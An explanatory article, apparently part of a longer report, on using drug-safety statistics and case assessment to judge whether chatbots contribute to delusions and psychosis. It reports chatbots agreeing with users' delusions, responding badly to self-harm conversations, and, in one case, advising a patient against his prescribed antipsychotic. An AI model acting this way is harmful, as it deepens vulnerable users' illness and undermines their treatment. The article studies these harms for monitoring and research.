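The choice between the two ratios matters less than where the analyst sets the threshold, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). A low threshold wastes staff time on false alarms, and a high one can miss real harms. For example, a harm with a relative risk of 1.5 might never reach a ratio of 2, however many people reported it. Many analysts therefore investigate when the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) is above 1. For A, the interval runs from about 2.5 to 9.2.

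Small counts can produce extreme ratios. If a little-used chatbot has only four reports in the register and one concerns delusions, it has about 15 times as many delusion reports as expected. The three-case minimum excludes this chatbot. Bayesian measures are more gradual. They start from the assumption that a product is like the rest and depart from it only as far as the evidence justifies. An estimate based on one or two reports therefore shrinks most of the way back towards "no difference", while one based on many reports barely changes.

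*Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, does this simply, by adding 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. The little-used chatbot's ratio of observed to expected reports then falls from about 15 to 2.7, while A's falls only from 3.7 to 3.4. (A's figure starts below 4.8 because the expected number now takes A's own reports into account.) With the same study's margin of error, A's true ratio could be as low as 1.7 and the other chatbot's as low as 0.2, so only A is a signal. The drawback of shrinkage is that a little-used product that really is dangerous will take longer to stand out.

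### What news coverage does to the ratio

Now suppose that a television programme features people who became deluded while using A. Another 24 families then send in reports about delusions that began before the broadcast, though neither the chatbot nor its users have changed. The register now contains 36 reports of delusions among 224 reports about A. The ratio rises from 4.8 to about 12.9, and chi-squared rises from 26 to about 184. The higher chi-squared makes chance a less likely explanation for the ratio, but it does not rule out publicity, which caused the increase.

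Publicity that increases every kind of complaint equally distorts the proportions much less. If the programme had doubled all the reports about A, delusions would still make up 6% of them. But most coverage of chatbots and mental health is about a specific harm, so it mainly increases reports of that harm.

Drug analysts call this kind of stimulated reporting *notoriety bias*, and it can spread to similar products. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, the withdrawal of cerivastatin, a cholesterol drug that could cause severe muscle breakdown, may have led people to report the same problem with other statins. The review suggests comparing reports from before and after the publicity, though it adds that recent studies have found notoriety to matter less for signal detection than analysts used to think. In the invented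 register, the ratio was already 4.8 before the broadcast, so the signal does not depend on the programme. If it had been 1.1, there would be little reason to trust the later ratio.

### Masking and the need for a shared database

The programme about A could also hide a problem with another chatbot. Suppose that 7 of the 200 reports about chatbot B, one of the "others" in the table, are of delusions. Before the broadcast, 35 of the 2,400 remaining reports, including A's, are of delusions, so B's ratio is 2.4, which meets the rule. Afterwards, the remaining reports include 59 of delusions among 2,424, and B's ratio falls to 1.4. B is no longer a signal, although its own reports have not changed. This effect, called *masking*, occurs when one product has so many reports of a harm that they raise the level against which analysts judge every other product.

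Masking can be severe in real data. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, a study of reports to the FDA about the death of bone tissue, included 34 drugs as controls because they should have no link to the condition. Their reporting odds ratios should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16, so a drug that doubled the risk could easily have looked safe. Drugs that slow bone loss, together with HIV drugs that had been the subject of lawsuits, accounted for 58% of all the cases. Removing the reports on those drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing those on steroids as well raised it to 0.44.

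The usual remedy is to repeat the analysis without the dominant product. Leaving A out of the comparison raises B's ratio to 3.3. Analysts can also compare each product with a wider range of products. *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* began by comparing attention-deficit drugs with one another, but 51.3% of the reports concerned a single drug, methylphenidate. The researchers therefore also compared each drug with all other medicines in children's reports. They note that serious masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects events that people rarely report. It would be more likely in a new register of chatbot delusions, because the register would be small, the event would be rare, and ChatGPT would probably account for most of the reports.

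A register that covered only chatbots would have a more basic weakness, because it could reveal which chatbots were worse than the rest but not a harm they all caused equally. The European Medicines Agency's method assumes that the comparison reports come from a diverse selection of products, most of which have nothing to do with the harm. Chatbots may well share the tendency to agree with users. If they all made delusions worse to the same degree, each would have a ratio of about 1 and the register would contain no signal, even if together they had harmed thousands of people.

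Detecting a harm common to all chatbots would require a database that also holds reports about other things people use alone for hours at night, such as social networks, video sites and games, and that applies one case definition to all of them. No such database exists, since the public AI incident databases collect news events. A developer could compare delusions as a share of complaints before and after an update to its own model, which might have been useful in April 2025, but outsiders would have to trust the developer's result.

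### Testing one product's reports as they arrive

Reports about a single chatbot can still be informative if the people who run the register know who uses the chatbot. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. Groups can be defined by anything the register records, such as age, hours of use or model version, and they may overlap. For each group, the test starts from the hypothesis that its share of the reports is no more than β times its share of the users, where β is chosen in advance. If the test rejects this hypothesis, the group is considered over-represented.

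Suppose that people under 25 make up 20% of a chatbot's users but 35% of the people in its reports of delusions. They are over-represented by a factor of 1.75. They may suffer more harm than other users, or they may simply be readier to report it. The two explanations multiply:

*over-representation = relative reporting rate × relative risk*

The relative reporting rate is the group's reports per actual case of harm, divided by the same figure for all users. Relative risk here compares the group with the average user, not with people who don't use the chatbot. Nobody knows the relative reporting rate, but we can assume an upper limit for it. If young users file at most 1.25 times as many reports per case as the average user, their relative risk must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4.

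The estimate depends on that assumption, which the reports alone cannot confirm. If young users filed twice as many reports per case, the same data would fit a relative risk of 0.875, which is below average. Even a true relative risk of 1.4 would not show that the chatbot caused harm, because first episodes of psychosis are most common in young people anyway. Comparing model versions would be more useful. If people using a new version accounted for 20% of users and 35% of reports, and were otherwise like everyone else, their age could not explain the difference.

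Whoever runs the register will want to check the results every time a report arrives, but ordinary significance tests aren't designed for repeated checks. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, that figure applies to a single check. Applying the test to a fresh batch of reports every month for a year would give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeated checks of a growing total reuse earlier data, so the risk rises more slowly, but anyone who keeps checking for long enough will almost certainly get a false alarm. Testing dozens of groups at the same time raises the risk further.

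Dai and colleagues adapt two kinds of test that stay valid no matter how often the analyst checks the data. The more successful one works like a series of bets. For each group, the analyst starts with an imaginary pound and bets part of it on the next report coming from that group. The odds are set so that she can expect to make money only if the group is over-represented by more than β. If it is not, the chance that her pound will ever grow to ten is at most one in ten. An analyst who accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm can therefore check after every report and raise the alarm at ten pounds. If she is testing 29 groups, she divides the 10% equally among them, so each pound has to grow to 290. That takes surprisingly few extra reports because the winnings compound.

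Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They took the reports from VAERS in the order they arrived and used 29 groups defined by age and sex. With β set at 2, the betting test identified men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. It identified boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May, around the time the vaccine was authorised for the younger boys in that group. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The task was easier in 2025 than it would have been in 2021, because the researchers already knew that myocarditis was the right condition to examine. They suggest that the case studies doctors published in early 2021 could have prompted the same choice.

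Their other data came from American mortgage applications in 2019, in which an earlier investigation had found racial disparities. The harm was being refused a loan despite healthy finances, and the groups were 115 combinations of race, sex and age. Nobody had filed reports, so the researchers simulated them. In one version, rejected applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain. In another, they were the least likely, so most complaints came from people whose rejection did not count as the harm.

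With β at 1.2, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports in the favourable version and 403 in the unfavourable one. The groups it identified had true relative risks averaging 1.70 and 1.65, so the unfavourable reporting made the results only slightly worse. The mathematics does not guarantee results this good, because some groups in the unfavourable version filed up to 2.7 times as many reports per case of harm as the average. With β at 1.6 and unfavourable reporting, a faster but less rigorous test identified groups with an average relative risk of only 1.05, which means they were hardly worse off than anyone else.

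The number of reports required rises steeply with β. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average number of reports the betting test needed in the favourable version from 638 to about 16,400. The researchers recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the method allows without further correction. If two groups are over-represented to the same degree, the test will tend to find the larger one sooner, so harm among the few people who talk to a chatbot all night would tend to take longer to find.

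The vaccine example involved only 61 reports, and the support group whose letters Morrin and colleagues analysed had already received 102 that described delusions. But those letters concerned several chatbots, and the test also requires data on the make-up of each chatbot's users, which only the developers have. A news story aimed at one group, such as parents of teenagers, could also make that group more or less willing to report partway through the test.

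### From an alert to an assessed signal

The first step after an alert is *validation*, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017), which the agency planned to update in 2026. Staff check whether the reports contain enough evidence of a new link between a drug and a harm, or a new aspect of a known link, to justify further analysis. They remove duplicates and check whether the harm is already in the product information. Then they look in the cases for evidence that the drug did or did not cause the harm, such as whether higher doses made it worse.

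To validate the alert about chatbot A, the staff would start with its 12 reports of delusions. Suppose that three are duplicates and two concern people who had delusions about A but had never used it. That leaves 7 reports of delusions among A's 195 reports, and the ratio falls from 4.8 to about 2.9, which still meets the rule. The staff should check the other chatbots' reports just as strictly, since cleaning only A's would bias the comparison in its favour. They would then read the seven remaining cases for details of dates, sleep, drugs and earlier illness. If five of the seven had begun within weeks of the same update, that would be more persuasive than the ratio.

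*Prioritisation* means deciding which signals cannot wait. It continues throughout the process and depends on the strength of the evidence, how serious the harm is and how many people it could affect. European regulators keep a list of conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Signal management*, staff give reports of these conditions special attention regardless of the statistics. A register of chatbot harms could treat a few kinds of event the same way. For instance, if a chat log contains advice to stop taking antipsychotic medication, someone should read it that day, without waiting for two more such reports.

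*Assessment* is a full review of all the available evidence on a validated signal, including clinical studies and laboratory work, to decide whether the product causes the harm. In Europe, a national regulator or a member of the agency's safety committee first has up to 30 days to confirm that the committee should review the signal. The assessment may lead to no action, a request for a study, a new warning or an urgent restriction. Regulators call a signal "refuted" if they cannot establish a causal link at that point, even if they have not ruled one out.

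Few alerts lead to a warning. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the agency's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, about two thirds of them from its database of reports. They closed 894 without validating them, put 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. They sent the other 33 to the safety committee, which also received 27 from national regulators. Of those 60 signals, 26 led to changes in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a formal review of the product, and 21 were unresolved at the end of the year. Journalists would usually be wrong to treat an alert as a discovery, but ignoring every alert would have caused regulators to miss 26 warnings that patients and doctors needed.

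Reading the cases takes most of the time. The FDA's database received more than two million reports in 2025, as Lopez, Boccia and Sessa note in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026). They had AI agents gather evidence on 1,562 pairs of drug and suspected reaction, and a human assessor then scored each pair from the agents' notes. The resulting verdicts, on a scale from "doubtful" to "definite", matched human experts' verdicts in 79% of pairs. That may be accurate enough to decide which cases an expert should read first, but not to replace the expert.

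A few trained people could validate and prioritise signals about chatbots with little more than the reports and some telephone calls. To complete an assessment, they would also need figures from chatbot A's developer on how many people used it, for how long and in which version.

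## Comparing cases with use and with the background rate

Reports about a chatbot can increase because each hour of use has become more harmful, because people use it more, or because more of those who fall ill send in a report. The three multiply:

*number of reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reports of delusions rise from 100 one year to 240 the next. If use doubled in that time, and press coverage made people one and a half times as likely to report, those two changes alone would have raised the count to 300, so harm per unit of use must have fallen by a fifth. If use and the likelihood of reporting both stayed the same, harm per unit of use must have risen to 2.4 times its earlier level. The report counts are the same in both cases. Figures on use help to tell them apart, but they don't account for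 the people who would have fallen ill without a chatbot.

### Cases that would occur anyway

To allow for coincidence, an analyst compares the number of cases observed with the number expected from the background rate. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined 44 estimates of how often adults under 65 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time. Their pooled rate is 26.6 per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year. The underlying studies all predate ChatGPT, so chatbots cannot have inflated the figure.

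If 500 million adults used chatbots throughout a year, the expected number of new cases among them would be:

*500,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 = 133,000*

Even if chatbots were harmless, about 360 chatbot users a day would become psychotic. If one in a thousand of their families contacted a journalist, the press would have 133 true stories a year of someone who used a chatbot and lost touch with reality.

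Suppose that chatbots raise the risk by 10%, a relative risk of 1.1. They would cause 13,300 extra cases a year, which is a serious harm. But ten out of every eleven cases among users would still be coincidental, so no one could detect the excess by reading case reports.

The excess is also smaller than the uncertainty about the background rate. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled rate runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, or 110,000 to about 158,000 expected cases. Rates vary far more between individual places, from 6.3 in Santiago, Spain, to 90.0 in an American study, and Jongsma and colleagues put more weight on this variation than on the average. Much of the variation reflects differences in the people who live in each place. In one multinational study, the rate was 44.2 at ages 18 to 24 and 5.5 at ages 60 to 64, so a chatbot popular with students would have many more coincidental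 cases than one popular with pensioners.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers find cases. For psychoses that are not mainly mood disorders, the pooled rate was 17.4 in studies that counted people arriving at psychiatric services and 90.9 in studies that used registers covering a whole health system. An analyst who searched a whole health system for chatbot users with psychosis, but took the background rate from studies of people arriving at psychiatric services, could find a fivefold excess that did not exist. It is safer to count users and non-users in the same records, over the same years and under the same case definition.

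The observed number of cases cannot come from spontaneous reports. The survey responses that Morrin and colleagues analysed included 102 reports of delusions, less than a thousandth of the expected 133,000. Very few cases of any origin end up in such a survey, so the shortfall does not show that chatbots protect people from psychosis.

The patients' histories are weak evidence that chatbots are making healthy people ill. Only 5.9% of the reports mentioned earlier psychosis, but the 133,000 coincidental cases are all first episodes too, so we should expect a low percentage whether or not chatbots are the cause. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, which is long enough for an unrelated illness to begin.

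The comparison works much better when a harm quickly follows a distinct event. Our 500 million users would have about 2,600 new cases in an average week. If a faulty update caused 13,300 more cases within a week of its release, hospitals would see about six times the usual number of these patients. The same 13,300 cases spread over a year would be hard to notice.

### How large a study would have to be

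A study that follows users and non-users can look for a small excess directly, if it is large enough. The usual standard is 80% power, which means that the study would detect a real effect of the stated size four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. For two groups of equal size, the person-years required in each are approximately:

*7.85 × (background rate + rate among users) ÷ (difference between the rates)²*

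The 7.85 follows from the chosen power and false-alarm risk. With a background rate of 26.6 per 100,000, the formula gives these sizes:

| Relative risk | Person-years in each group | Cases among non-users | Cases among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 89,000 | 24 | 47 |
| 1.5 | 295,000 | 78 | 118 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 million | 432 | 518 |
| 1.1 | 6.2 million | 1,650 | 1,810 |

Østergaard's team searched psychiatric notes from a Danish region with about 1.4 million residents. If half the residents used chatbots, one year of their records would be more than enough to detect a relative risk of 1.5. Detecting a relative risk of 1.1 would take about nine years, and the chatbots would be different products by then. The researchers would also need to know which residents used chatbots, and hospital notes rarely record that.

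A larger study reduces only the error due to chance. According to Jongsma and colleagues, men develop psychotic disorders at 1.44 times the rate of women. If 60% of the users in a study were men but only 40% of the non-users, that difference alone would produce a relative risk of about 1.07. Researchers can easily correct for sex, but it is harder to correct for loneliness or the early, undiagnosed stages of an illness, either of which may keep someone talking to a chatbot at night. A relative risk of 1.1, even from a very large study, would therefore be weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis.

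These calculations treat all users alike, but the harm may be concentrated among heavy users. Suppose that chatbots are harmless to 98% of users but multiply the risk by six for the 2% who talk to them for hours at a time. The average relative risk is still 1.1 and there are still 13,300 extra cases, but they all occur among 10 million people. Comparing those people with non-users would require fewer than 10,000 person-years in each group. (The formula is only rough here because the expected counts are small, about 2 cases among non-users and 13 among heavy users.) Data on how long people use chatbots could therefore help researchers more than a much larger sample would.

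OpenAI has begun to release a little of this information. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight. The average doesn't describe the people at most risk. The 2% figure is more useful, though a researcher would need to know whether the same teenagers are in that group each week and how many of them become ill. Jongsma and colleagues' rates start at age 18, so a study of teenagers would need a different background rate.

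### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15%, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

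At the pooled background rate, 800 million people would have about 4,100 new psychotic disorders a week, and 560,000 is 137 times that. This gap doesn't show that ChatGPT causes psychosis on a huge scale, because the 4,100 are people who fall ill that week, whereas the 560,000 include anyone who shows signs that week, however long ago they became ill. If a psychotic disorder produced visible signs for 2.6 years on average, coincidence alone would account for 0.07% of users. Nobody knows how long such signs last in people's chats, so the percentage is compatible with ChatGPT having caused none of these illnesses or many of them.

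The direction of cause is also uncertain. People who are already frightened or unable to sleep may turn to a chatbot because it is always available. OpenAI could investigate and publish how often signs first appear after months of ordinary use, and whether, among people with similar histories, those who use ChatGPT more show signs more often.

Many of the 560,000 may not be ill. OpenAI acknowledges that its system has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. In a study described by epocrates, a medical reference service, software flagged 87% of the public chatbot conversations that were about mental health and 5% of those that were not. A third of its flags were false alarms, which implies that about one conversation in ten was about mental health. If only 7 in 10,000 had been, nearly 99% of the flags would have been false alarms.

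OpenAI's system must be far more precise than that, or it would have flagged many more people. But if it wrongly flags just one healthy user in 2,000, and the 0.07% is the share of users it flags, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a large effect on the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially.

The share of messages is also a reason for caution about how serious the typical case is. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental Health Challenges* applies OpenAI's figure of 0.01% to 18 billion messages a week and gets 1.8 million messages related to psychosis or mania. That is an average of about three for each of the 560,000 people. If a few of them sent hundreds, most of the others can have sent only one or two.

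ChatGPT has since grown to more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). 0.07% of one billion is 700,000, but there is no good reason to expect the percentage to have stayed the same when the users, the models and perhaps the detection system have changed.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, cite OpenAI's figure alongside one from Anthropic. In 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic found severe "disempowerment potential", roughly the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, in fewer than 1 in 1,000. The share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic's figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, because Anthropic counted conversations and OpenAI counted people, and they were looking for different things. Gomez and colleagues want developers to agree on common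 categories, partly so that regulators can base tolerances on the results. Categories are easily confused even in their own paper, which includes suicidal thoughts in the 0.07% though OpenAI counts them separately.

### Estimating harm per use from public data

For someone monitoring a product, whether harm per use is rising or falling matters more than a single percentage. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, propose a way to estimate this from public data. Their method, SORT, starts with a question of the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where S is the subject at risk, O is the opportunity for harm, R is the risk event to count, and T is the timeframe.

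The analyst then estimates harm and exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3 is a range from experts.
- Tier 4 is abstention, for cases where the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The confidence in the result is that of the weaker estimate. Dividing harm by exposure in each period gives harm per exposure, and the two trends together determine the classification:

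| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

If either trend is too uncertain or too flat, the result is "Unclassifiable". Self-driving cars are easy to classify. American manufacturers have to report certain crashes, and reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. The distance driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million miles, so reported crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. The framework classifies this as "Mitigating" with a weight of 91%.

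Mengesha and colleagues' main example is chatbots and self-harm. They estimate the number of conversations each year in which an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. They treat these counts only as a lower bound, and had to combine sources to estimate the actual number.

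They started with ChatGPT's weekly users, used its share of chatbot traffic to estimate the users of all chatbots, and then took the American portion. This gave 34 million weekly chatbot users in the United States in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, as in OpenAI's estimate, which comes to 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. From OpenAI's test results, they inferred that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of such conversations through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

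The estimated number of bad conversations therefore rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, while bad conversations per relevant conversation fell from 0.60 to 0.33. Total harm grew because use grew faster than the chatbots improved. Mengesha and colleagues weight the classifications at 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable.

The model draws many possible values for the four estimates, assuming that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. By calculation from the published equations, harm per exposure falls as exposure rises in about 82% of the draws, both rise in 14%, and there is no clear change in 4%. The model then lowers the total weight of the classifications according to how much the draws disagree, and assigns the rest to Unclassifiable. The 58.6% weight is therefore lower than the probability that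 harm per exposure fell, which is about 82% under the model's assumptions. But the assumed errors are rough judgements. If the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of four, Unclassifiable would have the largest weight, at about 57%.

More seriously, the model draws harm and exposure independently, although here the harm figure is the exposure figure multiplied by the share of bad responses. Any error in the number of users affects both and cancels out when one is divided by the other. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 therefore depends entirely on the share of bad responses, which comes from one company's tests.

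OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The true number of bad conversations could therefore be far below 2.4 million or 4 million. Mengesha and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that a constant bias cancels out of a trend. That is true, but OpenAI's own measures differ on the size of the improvement. The drop from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%, whereas clinicians who compared the October 2025 model with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide. Applying the clinicians' figure from August onwards would reduce harm per exposure only to about 0.43 and give roughly 5 million bad conversations in 2025.

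The most doubtful assumption is that OpenAI's data apply to every chatbot, since ChatGPT's share of traffic was falling. If the other chatbots, with about a third of use in 2025, also responded badly 60% of the time in 2024 and did not improve, harm per exposure would be about 0.42 in 2025, or 0.48 with the clinicians' smaller improvement for ChatGPT. Both are still below 0.60. To reverse the trend, the other chatbots would have had to start out much better than ChatGPT and become much worse. That seems unlikely, so the direction of the trend is more certain than its size.

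An average over all chatbots can still hide an increase in harm from one product. Companion apps such as Character.AI had far fewer users than ChatGPT, but they were popular with teenagers and designed to be agreeable. Harm per use could have risen sharply on those apps without changing the overall average much. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing them separately, which would require figures that the companies have not published.

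Comparing whole years also hides changes within them. Under Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions, there were about 130,000 bad conversations in January 2024, about 640,000 in July 2025, and about 130,000 again in December 2025. A regulator who read in January 2026 that total harm had grown by two thirds would not have known that the monthly figure had fallen by four fifths since July. Monthly estimates would have been more useful, though they would depend even more on when OpenAI changed its models and how it tested them.

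These figures all count what chatbots wrote. A person may come to no harm after a bad response, or hurt themselves even after a good one. To learn how often bad responses lead to injury, researchers would have to link the conversations to what happened to the users afterwards.

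## Judging whether chatbots contribute to delusions

Doctors can sometimes link a single patient's delusions to a chatbot, because they can examine her and read what the chatbot wrote to her. Drug regulators also judge cases one at a time, and their methods show how much a single case can prove.

### Scoring a single case

Assessors look in particular at whether symptoms fade when the exposure stops (*dechallenge*) and whether they return when it resumes (*rechallenge*). A rash that clears when a patient stops a drug and comes back when she restarts it is much better evidence against the drug than a rash that appeared once.

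The Naranjo scale, which Canadian researchers published in 1981, uses ten questions to turn such observations into a score. A reaction that began after the patient took the drug adds 2 points, improvement after stopping adds 1, and a return after restarting adds 2. The assessor subtracts 1 point if something else could have caused the reaction and adds 2 if nothing else could. The other questions cover earlier conclusive reports, the effect of a placebo, the level of the drug in the blood, the effect of changing the dose, the patient's past reactions to similar drugs, and objective confirmation of the reaction. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

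The World Health Organization's scale uses categories instead of points. The assessor chooses one mainly by judging how well other causes explain the event. "Certain" requires plausible timing, a plausible response to stopping the drug and no other explanation. "Probable" requires that other explanations be unlikely. "Possible" means the timing fits but another illness or drug could also be responsible. "Unlikely" means the timing fits poorly and other explanations are plausible. Two more categories cover reports with too little information.

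The woman who believed that she could communicate with her dead brother seems at first to be an ideal case for these scales, because she recovered and then relapsed. Pierre and colleagues call her Ms. A. She worked in medicine and understood how language models work. After a long spell on call without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. She entered hospital hours after a night of this, recovered within a week, and was back three months later with similar delusions. Several other things changed over the same period:

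| | Before the first admission | In hospital | Before the second admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Overnight session with GPT-4o | Apparently none | Long conversations with GPT-5 |
| Methylphenidate (a stimulant) | 40 mg a day | Stopped | Restarted |
| Venlafaxine (an antidepressant) | 150 mg a day | Tapered | Restarted |
| Sleep | A "36-hour sleep deficit", then a sleepless night | Sedative at bedtime if needed | Too little, because of air travel |
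| Antipsychotic | None | Cariprazine | Stopped |
| Delusions | Developed | Resolved | Returned |

An assessor who took these events at face value would give the chatbot 2 points because the psychosis followed its use, 1 because it faded when the patient stopped and 2 because it returned after she resumed. The psychiatrists' examination might add 1 as objective evidence, and the other possible causes would subtract 1. The total of 5 makes the chatbot a "probable" cause. But methylphenidate gets the same points from the same events, plus 1 because doctors already know that stimulants can cause psychosis, for a total of 6. The assessor then has two probable causes and no way to choose between them. If the assessor answers "unknown" to the questions about stopping and restarting, because so much else changed at the same time, the chatbot's score falls to 2, or "possible". The chatbot is also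 rated "possible" on the World Health Organization's scale, since lack of sleep and the stimulant could explain both episodes.

The rechallenge is even weaker evidence because Ms. A returned to a different product. ChatGPT had automatically upgraded her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that her second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. They accept that this supports a coincidental role for the chatbot, but they conclude from the logs that it clearly helped the delusions form in the first episode. The two judgements are compatible, since someone can fall ill once with a chatbot's help and again without it. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who was not involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

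Other published cases have the same difficulty. The man in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* had taken psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept for about five hours in six nights. His hospital care plan included "no ChatGPT". He improved, but he was also taking an antipsychotic, sleeping normally and no longer using the other drugs. His doctors think the drugs are the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative.

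They have better evidence that the chatbot affected his treatment. It advised him against the antipsychotic the emergency department prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. Even that is not conclusive, because he refused the drug again weeks later, after he had agreed to restrict his chatbot use.

*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, some of which suggested that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she went to hospital. By then she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and total insomnia, which can all be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain.

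A doctor could not ethically give a recovered patient the chatbot again to see whether her delusions return. Some patients will start using it again on their own, though. A case in which sleep and medication stayed the same while chatbot use stopped and restarted would be much more informative than Ms. A's.

### Who uses chatbots heavily

Surveys don't rely on a few unusual patients. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 and analysed the answers of 952. They used a questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis, such as hearing faint voices or feeling watched, to divide respondents into elevated-risk and low-risk groups. A high score is a reason for a proper assessment but isn't a diagnosis.

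People at elevated risk were no more likely than others to have tried generative AI. But among those who had tried it, 22.0% of the elevated-risk group used it several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group (odds ratio 2.56). Of the people who used it several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of those who used it less often.

Long sessions, which the case reports tend to emphasise, had no clear link with risk. Sessions typically lasted more than 30 minutes for 13.3% of the elevated-risk group and 10.4% of the low-risk group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published comparison groups together everyone above 30 minutes, so it has no separate figures for the few people who talk to a chatbot all night.

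Buck and Maheux also asked about delusion-like experiences with AI. A quarter of the elevated-risk group agreed that AI had shown them how others were trying to control their actions, compared with 6% of the low-risk group. The study's design partly explains this gap, because people qualified for the elevated-risk group by reporting suspicious or unusual thoughts, and someone who has such thoughts will probably have some about AI.

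The survey took place at a single time, so it cannot establish whether chatbot use or symptoms came first. Chatbot use may bring on symptoms, people with symptoms may turn to chatbots, or something else, such as loneliness, may lead to both. At least part of the link probably comes from people with symptoms turning to chatbots. Years before ChatGPT existed, researchers had found that young people at high risk of psychosis used the internet more intensively. In the new survey, 46% of the elevated-risk group regarded a chatbot as a therapist, compared with 22% of the low-risk group, as we would expect if distressed people were looking for help.

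### How chatbots respond to delusions

If chatbots reliably questioned delusional beliefs, they would be unlikely to make them worse. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) summarises a *JAMA Psychiatry* study by Elaine Shen and colleagues that tested how ChatGPT responds to such beliefs. The researchers wrote 79 prompts expressing psychotic symptoms, such as grandiosity or suspicion, and 79 neutral prompts of similar length and language. They entered each prompt into three versions of ChatGPT, and two clinicians rated how appropriate the 474 responses were.

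For the free version, the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for psychotic prompts as for neutral ones. For GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version, they were nine times as high. Odds ratios this large are easy to misread. If 2% of the responses to neutral prompts had been less than fully appropriate (an invented figure), odds 43 times as high would mean about 47% of the responses to psychotic prompts were, not 86%. The ratings for neutral prompts show that the clinicians did not simply dislike everything ChatGPT wrote, but a chatbot also has far fewer opportunities to respond badly to an ordinary question.

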